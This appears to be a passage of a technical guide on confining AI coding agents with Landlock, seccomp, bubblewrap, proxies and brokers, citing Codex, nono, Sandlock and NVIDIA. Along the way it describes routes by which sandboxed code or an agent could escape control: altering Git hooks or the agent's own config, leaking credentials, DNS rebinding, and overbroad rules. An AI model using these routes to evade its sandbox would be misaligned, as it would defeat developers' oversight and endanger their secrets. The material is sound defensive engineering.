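| Reading | The project | The project | The list of requirements, Python, certificates |
| Changes | None | `EDIT`, `CREATE` and `DELETE` in source directories | `EDIT`, `CREATE` and `DELETE` in `.venv` and a scratch directory |
| Executing | Its own program | Its own program | Python, and a compiler if packages need building |
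| Network | None | None | TCP to the port of a local proxy |
| System calls | A narrow allowlist | A narrow allowlist | A broad allowlist that permits TCP sockets |
| Main difficulty | Secrets in the project can appear in the results | Saving by renaming requires rights on the whole directory | Packages can run their own code during installation |

The search tool can't change anything, but it can expose secrets because its output goes to the model. If the project contains a file of API keys, a broad search can return them, and the launcher may send them to the model's provider. Landlock can't hide one file inside a readable project, so the developer should keep such files outside it.

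The installer's proxy can limit connections to the package index's host name, which a port rule can't do. It also looks up host names itself, so the installer doesn't need DNS access. The installer's profile leaves out the project's source because installing dependencies doesn't usually require it. Hostile installation code then has little private data to send over its network connection.

### Measuring over-grant and breakage

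A profile can be too generous or too strict, and one measure can't show both. Let *G* be the set of file-and-right pairs that the profile grants, and let *U* be the pairs the tool used during the recorded runs. Held-out runs are further runs that the developer didn't use to write the profile. Let *L* be the pairs that these runs needed for a legitimate purpose. Then:

```
over-grant = |G \ U| / |G|      (granted but never used)
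breakage   = |L \ G| / |L|      (needed but denied)
```

For example, a rule that grants `READ_FILE` and `WRITE_FILE` on a directory of ten files grants 20 pairs of file and access right. If the tool reads all ten files and writes to two, it uses 12 pairs, so the over-grant is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

How the developer groups paths affects both measures. Suppose the recorded runs opened 600 files in Python's standard library, and the held-out runs opened 500, including 15 that the recorded runs never touched. With invented but plausible numbers, four ways of granting read access compare as follows:

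| Rules | Files granted | Over-grant | Breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each file in the recording | 600 | 0% | 3% (15 of 500) |
| Directories for packages, files for single modules | 1,000 | 40% | 0.6% (3 of 500) |
| `/usr/lib/python3.13` | 2,400 | 75% | 0% |
| All of `/usr` | 200,000 | 99.7% | 0% |

The third option is best here, despite its over-grant of 75%. The unused files are a public library and contain nothing secret, while a breakage of 3% would keep interrupting the tests. Granting all of `/usr` adds many more files without reducing breakage further.

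The same percentages would lead to a different choice in the developer's home directory. Over-grant counts an unused copy of a software licence the same as an unused private key, so adding the key to a profile with 2,400 other files would barely change it. A developer should therefore calculate over-grant separately for private files and for modification rights, where every unused pair is worth checking.

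The best way to calculate breakage is to record the held-out runs without restrictions and compare the recording with the rules. If the developer enforces the profile and counts denials instead, an early denial may stop the tool before it makes its other requests, making breakage look lower than it is. Someone also has to decide which accesses were legitimate. If the HTTP library looks for `.netrc` in the held-out runs too, the profile is supposed to refuse it, so that refusal isn't breakage.

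The trace events in Linux 7.3 can help find unused rights because they list the rights that each matching rule granted, but a listed right wasn't necessarily used. *Landlock Trace Events* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the kernel evaluates `TRUNCATE` whenever a program opens a file, even for reading. If a rule grants `TRUNCATE`, the event lists it whether or not the tool truncates anything. For renames and links that need a second check, the kernel evaluates every handled right. Counting all of these rights as used would underestimate over-grant. The events also slow down a busy tool, so Salaün recommends them only for targeted debugging.

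### How many runs to record

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the probability that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a plugin writes a crash report in 2% of test runs. Fifty runs will all miss it with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The developer needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
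|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

If a tool has ten independent behaviours, each occurring in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing all ten in 149 runs is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 262 runs.

These figures are optimistic because repeated runs are rarely independent. Fifty runs of the same tests on the same commit mostly repeat the same accesses. Twenty runs with different commits, failures and cache states will probably reveal more than another hundred identical ones. If the developer knows that a crash handler exists, making a test crash on purpose is even quicker.

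Because the agent keeps changing the code, a tight profile will inevitably cause some failures. The launcher can give the agent the path that the sandbox blocked, so that the agent can report the problem instead of guessing at the cause. A developer should still decide whether to add that path to the profile.

### Paths that depend on the machine

Repeated runs on one machine won't reveal what the tool needs on another. Brandt and colleagues tested Landlock with programs that use MPI, a system for exchanging messages between processes in scientific computing. On Fedora 40, Landlock blocked one MPI implementation, OpenMPI, when it tried to use shared memory, but a similar test on Ubuntu 24.04 worked. A profile based only on the Ubuntu runs would have shown no breakage in testing and still failed on Fedora.

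Their own web service, a gateway that lets outside users submit astrophysics calculations, shows how small a finished profile can be. The part that faces the internet may accept connections on port 80, connect to port 48879, and read eight paths:

| Paths | Probable use |
|---|---|
| `/proc/self/cgroup`, `/sys/fs/cgroup`, `/sys/devices/system/cpu/online`, `/proc/stat` | Working out how many threads to start |
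| `/etc/hosts`, `/etc/resolv.conf`, `/etc/host.conf`, `/etc/nsswitch.conf` | Looking up host names |

Brandt and colleagues describe these only as networking and threading files, but few developers would think of all eight without a recording. A rule for `/proc/self/cgroup` works for the process that will become the tool, but not when a child process opens the same path. This is because `/proc/self` leads to a different directory for each process, and a Landlock rule belongs to the file that the launcher opened. Granting `READ` on all of `/proc` would avoid the problem, but would also let the tool read the command lines of the developer's other programs.

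The gateway's second part submits the calculations to a job scheduler called Slurm. Brandt and colleagues couldn't find a working profile for this part in the time they had. Slurm's commands run as child processes and inherit their parent's restrictions, so the profile would have had to allow everything Slurm needs. They left this part unrestricted but let it accept connections only from the same machine. Developers face the same choice when an agent launches a tool that controls a large system. It is often easier to restrict the component that reads untrusted input and have it send narrow requests to a separate, trusted one.

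They also recommend giving each job its own writable directory, so that one user can't destroy another's results. But their sample settings allow reading and writing throughout the home directory. Developers often copy sample settings, so a profile based on these would start with far more access than the tool needs, and the excess would never cause an error.

### General-purpose shells

A test runner has a narrow purpose, but a shell runs whatever the agent asks for, so a recording of yesterday's commands is a poor guide to tomorrow's. A profile that covers every likely command has to combine the access they all need. With the tools above, the shell would need the installer's network access, the editor's write access and the test runner's read access at the same time, and hostile code in any one command could use all three.

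One option is to use a wide session profile and add a narrower layer for each known tool. This works when the launcher starts the tool itself, but less well when the agent types `pytest` into a shell that is already running. A wrapper could add the test runner's layer before starting Python, but the session profile also lets the shell start Python directly. Hostile code can therefore skip the wrapper, so only the session profile is certain to apply to it.

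nono gets around this by starting controlled tools outside the agent's sandbox. According to nono's project page, a trusted broker gives each tool its own file, network and credential rules, and the tool doesn't inherit the session's permissions. A tool can therefore have access that the shell lacks, which is impossible with nested Landlock layers. For example, `git` may use `ssh` while the agent itself may not. In a sample policy, GitHub's command-line program may list and view issues but do nothing else, and a proxy limits its token to the matching web requests. Help Net Security reports that a tool's authority ends when the call finishes. The cost is that the broker becomes part of the trusted code, and a mistake in how it checks a tool's arguments could give the agent more access than the session profile allows.

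The other answer is to separate setting up a project from running its code. In Wang and Zheng's example, `npm install` needs network access and write access to `node_modules`, but the tests that follow should have neither. Sandlock can detect that the test runner has started and withdraw permissions during the run. However, an installation script that never starts anything Sandlock recognises as a test runner might keep its network access.

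Two separate tool calls avoid this weakness because the launcher decides when the setup stage is over. The launcher should stop every process left over from setup before it starts the tests. Otherwise, a background process that still has network access could read whatever the tests write to a shared directory and send it out.

Separate stages work better when the order of work is known, as it usually is for installing and testing. For exploratory work in a shell, the session profile should exclude network access and all credentials, and the agent should request a separate tool for anything that needs them. This will sometimes interrupt the agent, but the developer no longer has to predict every command.

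### Profiles written by software

Recording tools derive permissions from what a program did, whereas several recent systems derive them from the task before anything runs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this has become practical because an agent's task arrives as text that software can process. It also points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however capable the agent is. The approach works well for choosing credentials and network access, but less well for file rules, because a request to "run the tests" doesn't indicate that Python will need `/etc/ld.so.cache`.

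In *KNOX* (2026), a planning component writes a manifest for each prompt, listing the permitted tools, the form of their parameters and the system calls they require. Seccomp and Landlock then confine the run, with Landlock limiting reading, writing, creating and removing files to the paths in the manifest. KNOX also uses hardware to produce evidence of which manifest was in force. That evidence covers the seccomp filter and the Landlock rules only indirectly, so a correct manifest doesn't by itself prove that the kernel received matching rules.

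A generated profile should pass an automatic check before use. *ClawLess* (2026) requires that a sandbox's permissions for any resource be a subset of the agent's, and the agent's a subset of the monitor's. A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions, reports policies that break such rules. Landlock's layers already prevent a tool's profile from exceeding the session profile, but the check would still reveal the generator's mistake. The check can't detect unnecessary permissions that stay within the outer limits. For example, if the session may read the whole home directory, a generated profile that allows the same access will pass.

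Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, train the model to use fewer permissions without changing which ones it is granted. For each task, they define in advance which permissions are sufficient and count the use of any others as an error. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks and tested it in 2,896 attempts at 500 others. These errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The results are for one selected training run, so a typical run may do worse.

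These percentages measure how often the model overstepped, so they don't show whether a kernel profile grants too much or breaks the tool. They also don't cover a hostile package that runs its own code, because the model's restraint doesn't limit that code. Tu and Tu say that the training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxing. Their lists of sufficient permissions could still be useful for testing profile generators. A developer could compare a generated profile with the list for the same task and count the extra and missing permissions.

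## How coding agents use Landlock in practice

OpenAI first used Landlock to limit which files Codex's commands could change on Linux, then made bubblewrap the default in March 2026. The main difficulty was protecting a few directories inside a writable project. Sandlock, Landstrip and nono still rely on Landlock and add other components to do what it cannot.

### Codex's Landlock sandbox

In an early version of Codex for Linux, the host program created a thread, applied Landlock and seccomp to that thread alone, and started the command from it. In May 2025, OpenAI moved this work into a helper process. According to the commit message, the old approach was harder to reason about and needed quite different code from the macOS version, which uses Apple's Seatbelt sandbox.

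The helper is a copy of Codex that Codex starts under the name `codex-linux-sandbox`. The copy checks its name as soon as it starts, applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter, and then calls `execvp` to replace itself with the requested command. It does this before starting the runtime that would create more threads, so no thread should escape the restrictions.

According to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), Codex CLI in November 2025 used Landlock to allow writes only to directories the user had approved, and seccomp to block outgoing network access. Landlock was still the default in February 2026, when OpenAI offered bubblewrap behind a temporary setting. By then, the Landlock version also used mounts to protect some paths.

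### Why bubblewrap became the default

Codex lets commands write to the project but keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. According to OpenAI's November 2026 article, this is meant to stop the agent from changing Git hooks or Codex's own settings in `.codex/config.toml`. A changed hook would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit.

Both directories are exceptions to a broader permission, which Landlock rules can't express because a rule never takes rights away. Windows access lists can deny access as well as grant it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that gave the sandbox's identity write access to the project, then explicitly denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

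OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* records the switch to bubblewrap on 11 March 2026. The summary lists the changes but gives no reason for them. A commit the next day is more explicit, and rejects configurations that OpenAI says "legacy Landlock cannot represent safely". The last column below shows what would happen if a launcher translated each of the five rules in the commit's example policy directly into a Landlock rule.

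| Rule | Intended result | Result in Landlock |
|---|---|---|
| `/` may be read | Readable | Readable |
| `/code` may be written | Writable | Writable |
| `/code/.git` may be read | Read-only | Writable, because of the rule on `/code` |
| `/code/secrets` is closed | No access | Readable and writable, for the same reason |
| `/code/secrets/tmp` may be written | Writable | Writable |

OpenAI gives this as a reason for restricting the Landlock fallback, but not for changing the default. It is still the most likely explanation for both changes, since they came a day apart and bubblewrap can enforce all five rules.

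Developers can still select Landlock with the `use_legacy_landlock` setting, but only if Codex's older, simpler settings could express an equivalent policy. The command for trying out the sandbox is still called `codex debug landlock`, although bubblewrap now normally enforces the file rules.

### How Codex assembles the sandbox

The April 2026 edition of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes what happens before a command starts:

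1. Bubblewrap creates new user and process namespaces. If the command may not use the network, it also creates an empty network namespace.
2. It mounts the whole filesystem read-only.
3. It mounts the writable directories over the read-only view.
4. It mounts the protected directories inside them read-only again.
5. The helper sets no_new_privs and installs a seccomp filter for network calls.

When rules overlap, Codex applies the broader path before the narrower one. In one five-rule example, it makes `/code` writable, hides `/code/secrets`, and then reopens `/code/secrets/tmp`.

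Codex also handles protected paths that aren't ordinary directories. In some Git checkouts, `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, so Codex protects that directory too. If `.codex` doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts `/dev/null` in its place to stop the command from creating it. A Landlock rule couldn't refer to the missing directory.

A profile can hide files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`. Codex searches for matching files before a command starts and masks each one. A matching file that appears while the command is running stays readable until Codex builds the next sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* also describes a setting that limits how deep the search goes, which saves time in large projects but leaves matching files below the limit readable.

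### What the switch broke

Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, which some systems restrict. Ubuntu has an AppArmor profile that allows `/usr/bin/bwrap` to create them, but Codex 0.115.0 used a bundled copy of bubblewrap. The profile didn't cover that copy, so sandboxed commands failed on affected machines even where the system's bubblewrap worked.

Within a week of the switch, OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy of `bwrap`. A later version uses the first `bwrap` on the program search path outside the current working directory. Excluding that directory is sensible because the agent can usually write to it and could otherwise supply its own `bwrap`.

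OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells Linux users to install their distribution's bubblewrap package. For systems where that isn't enough, it gives a command that turns off AppArmor's restriction on user namespaces. The package is the better solution where it works, because the command lifts the restriction for every program on the machine and exposes kernel code that Ubuntu keeps ordinary processes from reaching.

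Version 1 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) can't create user namespaces, so OpenAI made Codex reject sandboxed commands there with a clear message. A new view of the filesystem can also lack things that programs expect. According to Daniel Vaughan, sandboxed commands on Linux couldn't access devices such as `/dev/urandom` before Codex 0.105.0, which broke some development tools.

### The default profile and its costs

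Codex's `:workspace` profile lets commands write to the project and the system's temporary directories, with the broad read access and disabled network described earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that API keys may stay readable. Users can prevent this with a profile that denies reading by default, then allows the project and `:minimal`, a group of paths containing the system files that common tools need. OpenAI gives a complete example of such a profile. Under it, a compiler or language runtime in an unusual place, such as the user's home directory, will fail until somebody adds a rule for it.

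The other drawback is that code changed inside the project may later run outside the sandbox, as in the earlier example of the altered formatter. OpenAI adds that the change may not appear in `git status`, because developers often configure Git to ignore `node_modules`, the directory that holds JavaScript dependencies. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to prevent this. That may help with the model's own mistakes, but a hostile test script can edit `node_modules` regardless of how the model was trained.

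A developer could make `node_modules` read-only with another carve-out and install dependencies under a separate profile. This would protect the editor from altered packages, but some build tools keep caches there and would need to store them elsewhere.

The profile covers only commands that run on the user's machine. OpenAI says separate controls apply to external tool servers, app connectors and browser control. An agent that can send a file through one of these can still do so when its shell has no network access.

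### What happens after a denial

Codex keeps the sandbox separate from the approval policy, which determines when it asks the user for permission. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when a task needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, so it has to complete the task with the access the sandbox already allows.

Suppose the agent tries to install a Python package, and the command fails because it has no network access. The user can respond in several ways:

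| Response | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let this command run outside the sandbox | The command and its children get the user's full permissions | The package's installation code can read the SSH key |
| Add a rule that allows commands with the same beginning | Similar commands run outside the sandbox without another request | The same, but with no further warning |
| Allow the package index in the profile | Sandboxed commands can connect to that host | Later commands in the session can use the connection too |
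| Refuse | The sandbox stays the same | The task may remain unfinished |

OpenAI says a rule for one kind of command is often better than broadly expanding access. Such a rule makes more sense for a fixed program whose arguments limit what it can do. It would be a poor choice for a package installer or test runner, because both run code the user hasn't seen. For the installer, the user should allow access to the package index and remove that permission after installation.

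According to Wiesen, before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. A sandbox that permits routine work reduces the number of approval requests, so users have more reason to read them.

In its own work with Codex, OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer for approval requests. The reviewer is meant to let routine tasks continue and stop riskier ones. OpenAI's managed settings restrict Codex to read-only or workspace mode. OpenAI also lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

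### Limiting connections to named hosts

A Landlock port rule that lets a program reach a package index also lets it reach an attacker's server on the same port, so agent sandboxes use a proxy to check the destination. The sandbox also has to block connections that bypass the proxy. In an early Windows prototype, Wiesen set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and put dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones in the search path. Many ordinary programs then failed to connect, but any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. The finished version runs commands as a separate Windows user and uses firewall rules to block that user's network access.

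On Linux, Codex can enforce the same restriction with a network namespace. The command's traffic takes this route:

1. The command connects to a TCP port inside its own network namespace.
2. A helper forwards the data through a UNIX socket to a process outside.
3. That process passes it to the proxy, which checks the requested domain.

A program that ignores the proxy settings has no other route to the internet. Once the bridge is running, OpenAI's filter also stops the command from creating new UNIX sockets. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but the command needs `connect` to reach the proxy, so the filter can no longer block that call completely. Without a limit on UNIX sockets, the command could use `connect` to reach the SSH agent or the Docker daemon, because a network namespace doesn't hide socket files.

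The filter also blocks `socketpair`, which Codex had earlier allowed so that `cargo clippy` would work. A tool that runs with the network off may therefore fail when the proxy is on.

In a Codex profile, `*.example.com` covers only subdomains, while `**.example.com` also includes `example.com` itself. Rules that deny a domain override rules that allow it. By default, the proxy also blocks host names that resolve to local or private addresses. Otherwise, the owner of an allowed domain could point it at a service on the developer's machine, an attack called DNS rebinding.

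These rules limit where data can go, but OpenAI notes that they don't establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. For example, if a profile allows connections to a code-hosting site, hostile code may be able to upload the project to an attacker's account there.

### nono and stand-in credentials

nono uses Landlock on Linux and, as described earlier, can start each controlled tool with its own permissions. It also keeps real credentials away from these tools. Help Net Security describes how this works: the tool receives a "phantom" credential, which is useless outside nono, and a trusted proxy replaces it with the real one when the tool makes a request to an approved service. The proxy can fetch the real credential from the system keychain or a password manager.

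A tool that prints its environment variables or sends them to an attacker therefore reveals only the phantom credential. The tool can still misuse the service while it is running, so the proxy's request rules matter as much as the phantom credential. For example, if the real token permits deleting repositories and the proxy accepts deletion requests, the tool can delete repositories without seeing the token.

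This technique also works without Landlock. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that adds secrets to requests from its sandboxes, with a separate handler for each host. Cloudflare argues that an ordinary API token is the easiest way to give an agent access but also the least secure, because the sandbox could leak it. A developer could use such a proxy with Codex, a container or a virtual machine.

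### Sandlock's division of work

Sandlock makes each decision as early as it safely can. Wang and Zheng use Landlock and seccomp for rules known before the tool starts, such as which directories it may read. The supervisor described earlier handles decisions that depend on what the tool is doing. If neither approach can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation.

The supervisor can restrict connections to particular hosts without a network namespace. It looks up each allowed host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result. This prevents DNS rebinding, but it rules out patterns such as `*.example.com`. A long-running tool may also lose access if the host's address changes. Several sites can share one address, so hostile code might reach a different site through an allowed connection.

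For finer control, Sandlock can send web requests through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path. For example, a rule could let a tool read issues from a service but not create them. With HTTPS, the proxy can see these details only if the tool trusts a certificate that Sandlock provides. Programs with their own list of trusted certificates may reject it.

Sandlock can also capture a tool's file changes in a separate directory. After the run, the developer or host program can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This is another way to protect `.git`, because an unwanted hook would show up before it reached the real project, but it only helps if somebody checks the changes before applying them. Discarding the changes can't undo anything the tool sent over the network.

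Sandlock can separate private data from risky processing by connecting commands through pipes and giving each its own permissions. In Wang and Zheng's example, one command reads a private file and passes its contents to another that can't open the file's directory. An attacker who controls the second command gets the data in the pipe but not the other files. These permissions can't prevent a compromised first command from sending misleading data to the second.

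Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock barely slowed Redis, an in-memory database. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed. Python, `make`, Node.js and `pytest` also ran unmodified in Sandlock once each had access to its temporary directories. Wang and Zheng leave a wider compatibility study to future work, so unusual build tools may need more adjustment.

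### Landstrip and Anthropic's file policy

Landstrip tests how much of an existing agent sandbox's policy Landlock can enforce. Its developer, Jarkko Sakkinen, says that version 0.3.0 fully implements Anthropic's filesystem policy with Landlock rules. It implements most of the network policy with Landlock's port rules and a seccomp broker, a small process that handles `bind` and `connect` calls, but it lacks a list of allowed and denied domains.

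Sakkinen doesn't explain how Landstrip translates the file policy. If Landstrip uses only Landlock rules, a read-only directory inside a writable one needs the workaround described earlier for `.git`, with the same drawbacks. Developers moving a policy from bubblewrap to Landstrip should test this case first.

He worries more about how fast an agent can react than about how clever it is, and concludes that a sandbox must be free of race conditions. This applies to Landstrip's own broker, which would create the race described earlier if it checked the address of a `connect` call and then let the call continue.

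### Choosing between Landlock, mounts and virtual machines

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026), also in the table, describes an alternative. Its prototypes leave the agent on the developer's machine but send every command to a separate Linux environment that can access only selected folders and hosts. One uses WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation, and the others use Apple's containers and QEMU, which runs virtual machines.

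| Design | Carve-outs | Control by host | User namespaces | What must be trusted besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's default | Yes, with mounts | Yes, with a proxy | Required | The helper, bubblewrap, the proxy and its bridge |
| nono | Not with Landlock rules alone | Yes, with a proxy | Not needed for Landlock | The tool broker and credential proxy |
| Sandlock | The policy accepts denied paths, and the developer can review captured changes | Yes, with a supervisor | Not required | About 7,000 lines of Rust, including the supervisor |
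| Landstrip | Only what Landlock rules can express | Not in version 0.3.0 | Not needed for Landlock or seccomp | The launcher and network broker |
| Willison's QEMU prototype | The developer chooses which folders to share | Yes | Not needed for the virtual machine | The virtual machine software and the connection to the host |

Landlock is the easiest sandbox to add to an existing agent, because it needs neither administrator privileges nor user namespaces. Its rules refer directly to the developer's files, so the installed compilers and libraries keep working. It suits a formatter, search tool or test runner whose profile doesn't need exceptions inside an allowed directory.

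Mounts are better than Landlock for a general-purpose shell that works in a Git repository. They protect `.git` without preventing the shell from creating files next to it, and they block operations such as `chmod` that Landlock can't restrict. These protections don't depend on the kernel's Landlock version. However, mounts require a more complicated launcher and can cause failures like the one on Ubuntu.

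A launcher can use mounts to protect `.git` and a Landlock layer to restrict the tool's access to everything else. This doesn't help on a machine without user namespaces, unless an administrator or a container has already set up the mounts.

Virtual machines offer the strongest protection against code that might attack the kernel, and an agent can damage one without affecting the developer's own system. But it is difficult to reproduce the developer's tools inside them. For example, one of Willison's prototypes downloads Alpine Linux, which uses a different C library from Debian and Ubuntu, so compiled packages from the developer's machine may not run there. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, partly because Codex needs to work on the user's real project with their own tools.

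A virtual machine doesn't protect anything the developer shares with it. If the whole project is writable from inside, a command can change `.git/hooks` just as it could on the host. The developer still has to share that directory read-only or review the changes before using them.

Sakkinen recommends an inner sandbox to protect the user's files, surrounded by a container with a disposable filesystem to protect the rest of the system. He suggests gVisor for the container and would let the agent use `sudo` there without a password. However, `no_new_privs` stops `sudo` from working inside the inner sandbox, so the agent would need a separate way to install system packages. Programs in gVisor make their system calls to gVisor's own kernel, so Landlock works there only if that kernel supports it. The launcher should check the Landlock version inside the container instead of relying on the host's.

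## Rules that grant more than intended

When a rule grants too much, the tool still works and nobody has a reason to look at the rule again, whereas a rule that is too strict usually breaks the tool, so somebody fixes the profile. For each faulty rule, the tables below list what its author expected, what the kernel allows, and a correction. The examples use the Python project in `/home/dev/project` and the groups of rights from the earlier profiles.

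### Rights that the ruleset does not handle

| Rules as written | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle all file rights but no network rights, and add no port rules | No network access | Connections to any port on any host | Handle every network right the kernel supports |
| Handle `WRITE` only, and grant `READ` and `WRITE` on `project` | The tool can read only the project | Reading every file the user can read | Handle `READ` as well |
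| Handle `WRITE_FILE` but not `TRUNCATE`, and grant only `READ` on `project` | The tool can't change the project | Emptying any file the user may write to | Handle both rights and grant neither |
| Handle both, and grant `WRITE_FILE` without `TRUNCATE` on `project/logs` | The tool can only add to existing logs | Overwriting any part of a log | Let the tool write to a pipe, and have the launcher add to the log |

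Landlock blocks connections to a port without a rule only if the ruleset handles the right to connect. A developer used to firewalls may assume that such a port is always closed.

The kernel catches some of these mistakes by returning an error for a ruleset that handles nothing, or for a rule that grants an unhandled right. However, a common compatibility technique can hide the second error. To let the same launcher run on old and new kernels, Salaün recommends that it remove from each rule any right the ruleset doesn't handle, and skip the rule if no rights remain. But if the author forgot to handle `READ`, the launcher also removes `READ` from every rule, so the kernel returns no error and the tool can read the whole disk. It is safer to remove only the rights that the kernel's ABI version lacks, because the kernel will still reject a rule for a right that the author forgot to handle.

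A complete list of handled rights can also become incomplete when newer kernels add rights. A launcher written for Linux 6.1 doesn't handle truncation or ports, so it leaves both open even on Linux 7.3. The developer has to add the new rights and retest the tool whenever the machines move to a newer kernel.

Emptying a file doesn't require `WRITE_FILE`, so if the ruleset doesn't handle `TRUNCATE`, a search tool with a supposedly read-only profile can destroy the developer's uncommitted work.

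The `WRITE_FILE` right allows writing at any position in a file, so granting it alone doesn't make a log append-only. The launcher could open the log in append mode and pass the descriptor to the tool, but the tool could switch append mode off with `fcntl`, which Landlock can't restrict. The launcher could instead give the tool a pipe and write the output to the log itself, so that the tool never has the log open.

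### Directories that contain more than the tool needs

| Rule as written | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `READ` on `/home/dev/.config` | The formatter can find its settings | Reading every program's settings, including saved access tokens | `READ_FILE` on the formatter's own settings file |
| `READ` on `/home/dev/project` | The tool can read the source | Reading a `.env` file of API keys in the project | Move the keys out of the project, or hide the file with a mount |
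| `READ` and `WRITE` on `/tmp` | The tool has somewhere to put temporary files | Reading and changing the temporary files of the developer's other programs | The same rights on a new directory for each run |

A directory rule also covers files created after the rule was written. If the developer later installs a cloud provider's command-line client and it saves a token in `.config`, the formatter can read the token without any change to its profile. Reviewing the directory's contents when writing the rule would not have revealed this problem.

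Wang and Zheng argue that a sandbox on a developer's machine must deny the rest of the home directory by default. NVIDIA takes a similar approach but allows specific exceptions, such as read access to `~/.ssh/gitlab-key`. With that exception, a tool that fetches code from GitLab can read that key but not the others in `.ssh`. The tool can still copy the key, so a proxy that holds the credential is better if the service supports one.

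Permission to use all of `/tmp` lets the tool delete files that the developer's editor or browser keeps there. Linux stops users from deleting each other's files in `/tmp`, but the tool runs under the developer's own account, so this protection doesn't apply. The risk is easy to miss because every user of the machine can already write to `/tmp`.

A shared temporary directory can also connect two tools that the developer meant to separate. Suppose the test runner can read private source code but has no network access, while the package installer has network access but can't read the source. If both can use `/tmp`, hostile code in the tests can leave a copy of the source there, and hostile code in a package can later upload it. Each profile looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to compare them to notice the problem.

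The launcher should give each run's directory an unpredictable name and make it accessible only to the developer's account. Deleting the directory after the run prevents the next tool from having access to its contents. The same applies to `/var/tmp` and to `/dev/shm`, which programs use for shared memory.

### Files that other programs execute or trust

Write access to a file can let a sandboxed tool run commands outside the sandbox if another program later executes the file or takes instructions from it.

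| Rule as written | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `WRITE` on `project` | The agent can edit source code | Changing Git hooks, editor tasks and the agent's own settings | `WRITE` on the source directories only, or read-only mounts over the sensitive paths |
| `WRITE` on `/home/dev/.local` | The installer can add a command-line program | Replacing programs that the developer's shell will run | `WRITE` on a virtual environment in the project |
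| `EDIT` on `/home/dev/.gitconfig` | The agent can set the author's name for commits | Changing where Git sends data and which programs it starts | No write access, with the name in an environment variable |

NVIDIA gives several examples from the home directory. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` automatically. Someone who can edit `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` can change the addresses in them so that Git or `curl` sends sensitive data to another server. A tampered copy of `python` or `node` in `~/.local/bin` may run whenever the developer types its name.

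Agents also use files that contain commands or scripts, often stored inside the project. Hooks are shell commands that the agent runs on certain events, such as when the user submits a prompt. Settings may contain the commands that start local tool servers, and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) can include scripts. NVIDIA warns that hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox. If a tool adds a malicious hook and the developer commits it, everyone who clones the repository gets the hook too.

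GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) shows that a settings file can act much like a program. Codex CLI 0.23.0 and earlier loaded `.env` and `.codex/config.toml` from the current project without asking the user, and commands in those files could run as soon as the user started Codex. A developer reviewing a profile should therefore check what loads each writable file, because it is hard to tell from a file's name what the file can do.

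### NVIDIA's advice on configuration files

NVIDIA says agents must not be able to modify application-specific configuration files, wherever they are stored. The user can't approve an exception and has to make any change by hand. NVIDIA is less strict about other files outside the workspace, which an agent may write to if the user approves.

Refusing exceptions makes sense because a change to a configuration file is hard to judge from an approval request. The change may look like one harmless line of text, and the commands it triggers may not run until days later. These edits are also rare enough that making them by hand takes little effort. To add a tool server, the agent can write the proposed settings to an ordinary file for the developer to read and copy.

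Blocking writes is more inconvenient for files that agents change regularly. Many developers ask an agent to keep its own instructions up to date in a file such as `CLAUDE.md`. NVIDIA still includes instruction files among those to block because a malicious change could influence the agent in every later session. Copying in a proposed change works here too, though it may become tedious if the agent updates the file every day.

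Git is more awkward because a commit writes new objects and references to `.git`, so the agent can't commit if the whole directory is read-only. Mounting only `.git/hooks` and `.git/config` read-only would allow commits, but some ordinary operations would still fail. One is creating a branch that tracks a remote one, because Git saves the tracking setting in `.git/config`. For most projects, this is a better compromise than blocking commits or leaving hooks writable.

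Applying the advice to all configuration files would be impractical, because an agent that can't edit `pyproject.toml`, `package.json` or a `Makefile` can't add a dependency or change the build. These files influence which commands run, but NVIDIA's detailed explanation is mostly about agents' settings and extensions, so a profile can reasonably leave build files writable. The developer should then review changes to them before building outside the sandbox, or always build inside it.

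NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor, including hooks and tool servers, in a sandbox. A malicious hook would then have much less access, so a mistake in the write rules would matter less. But the editor's profile has to cover everything the developer does in it, so it is much broader than a tool's profile.

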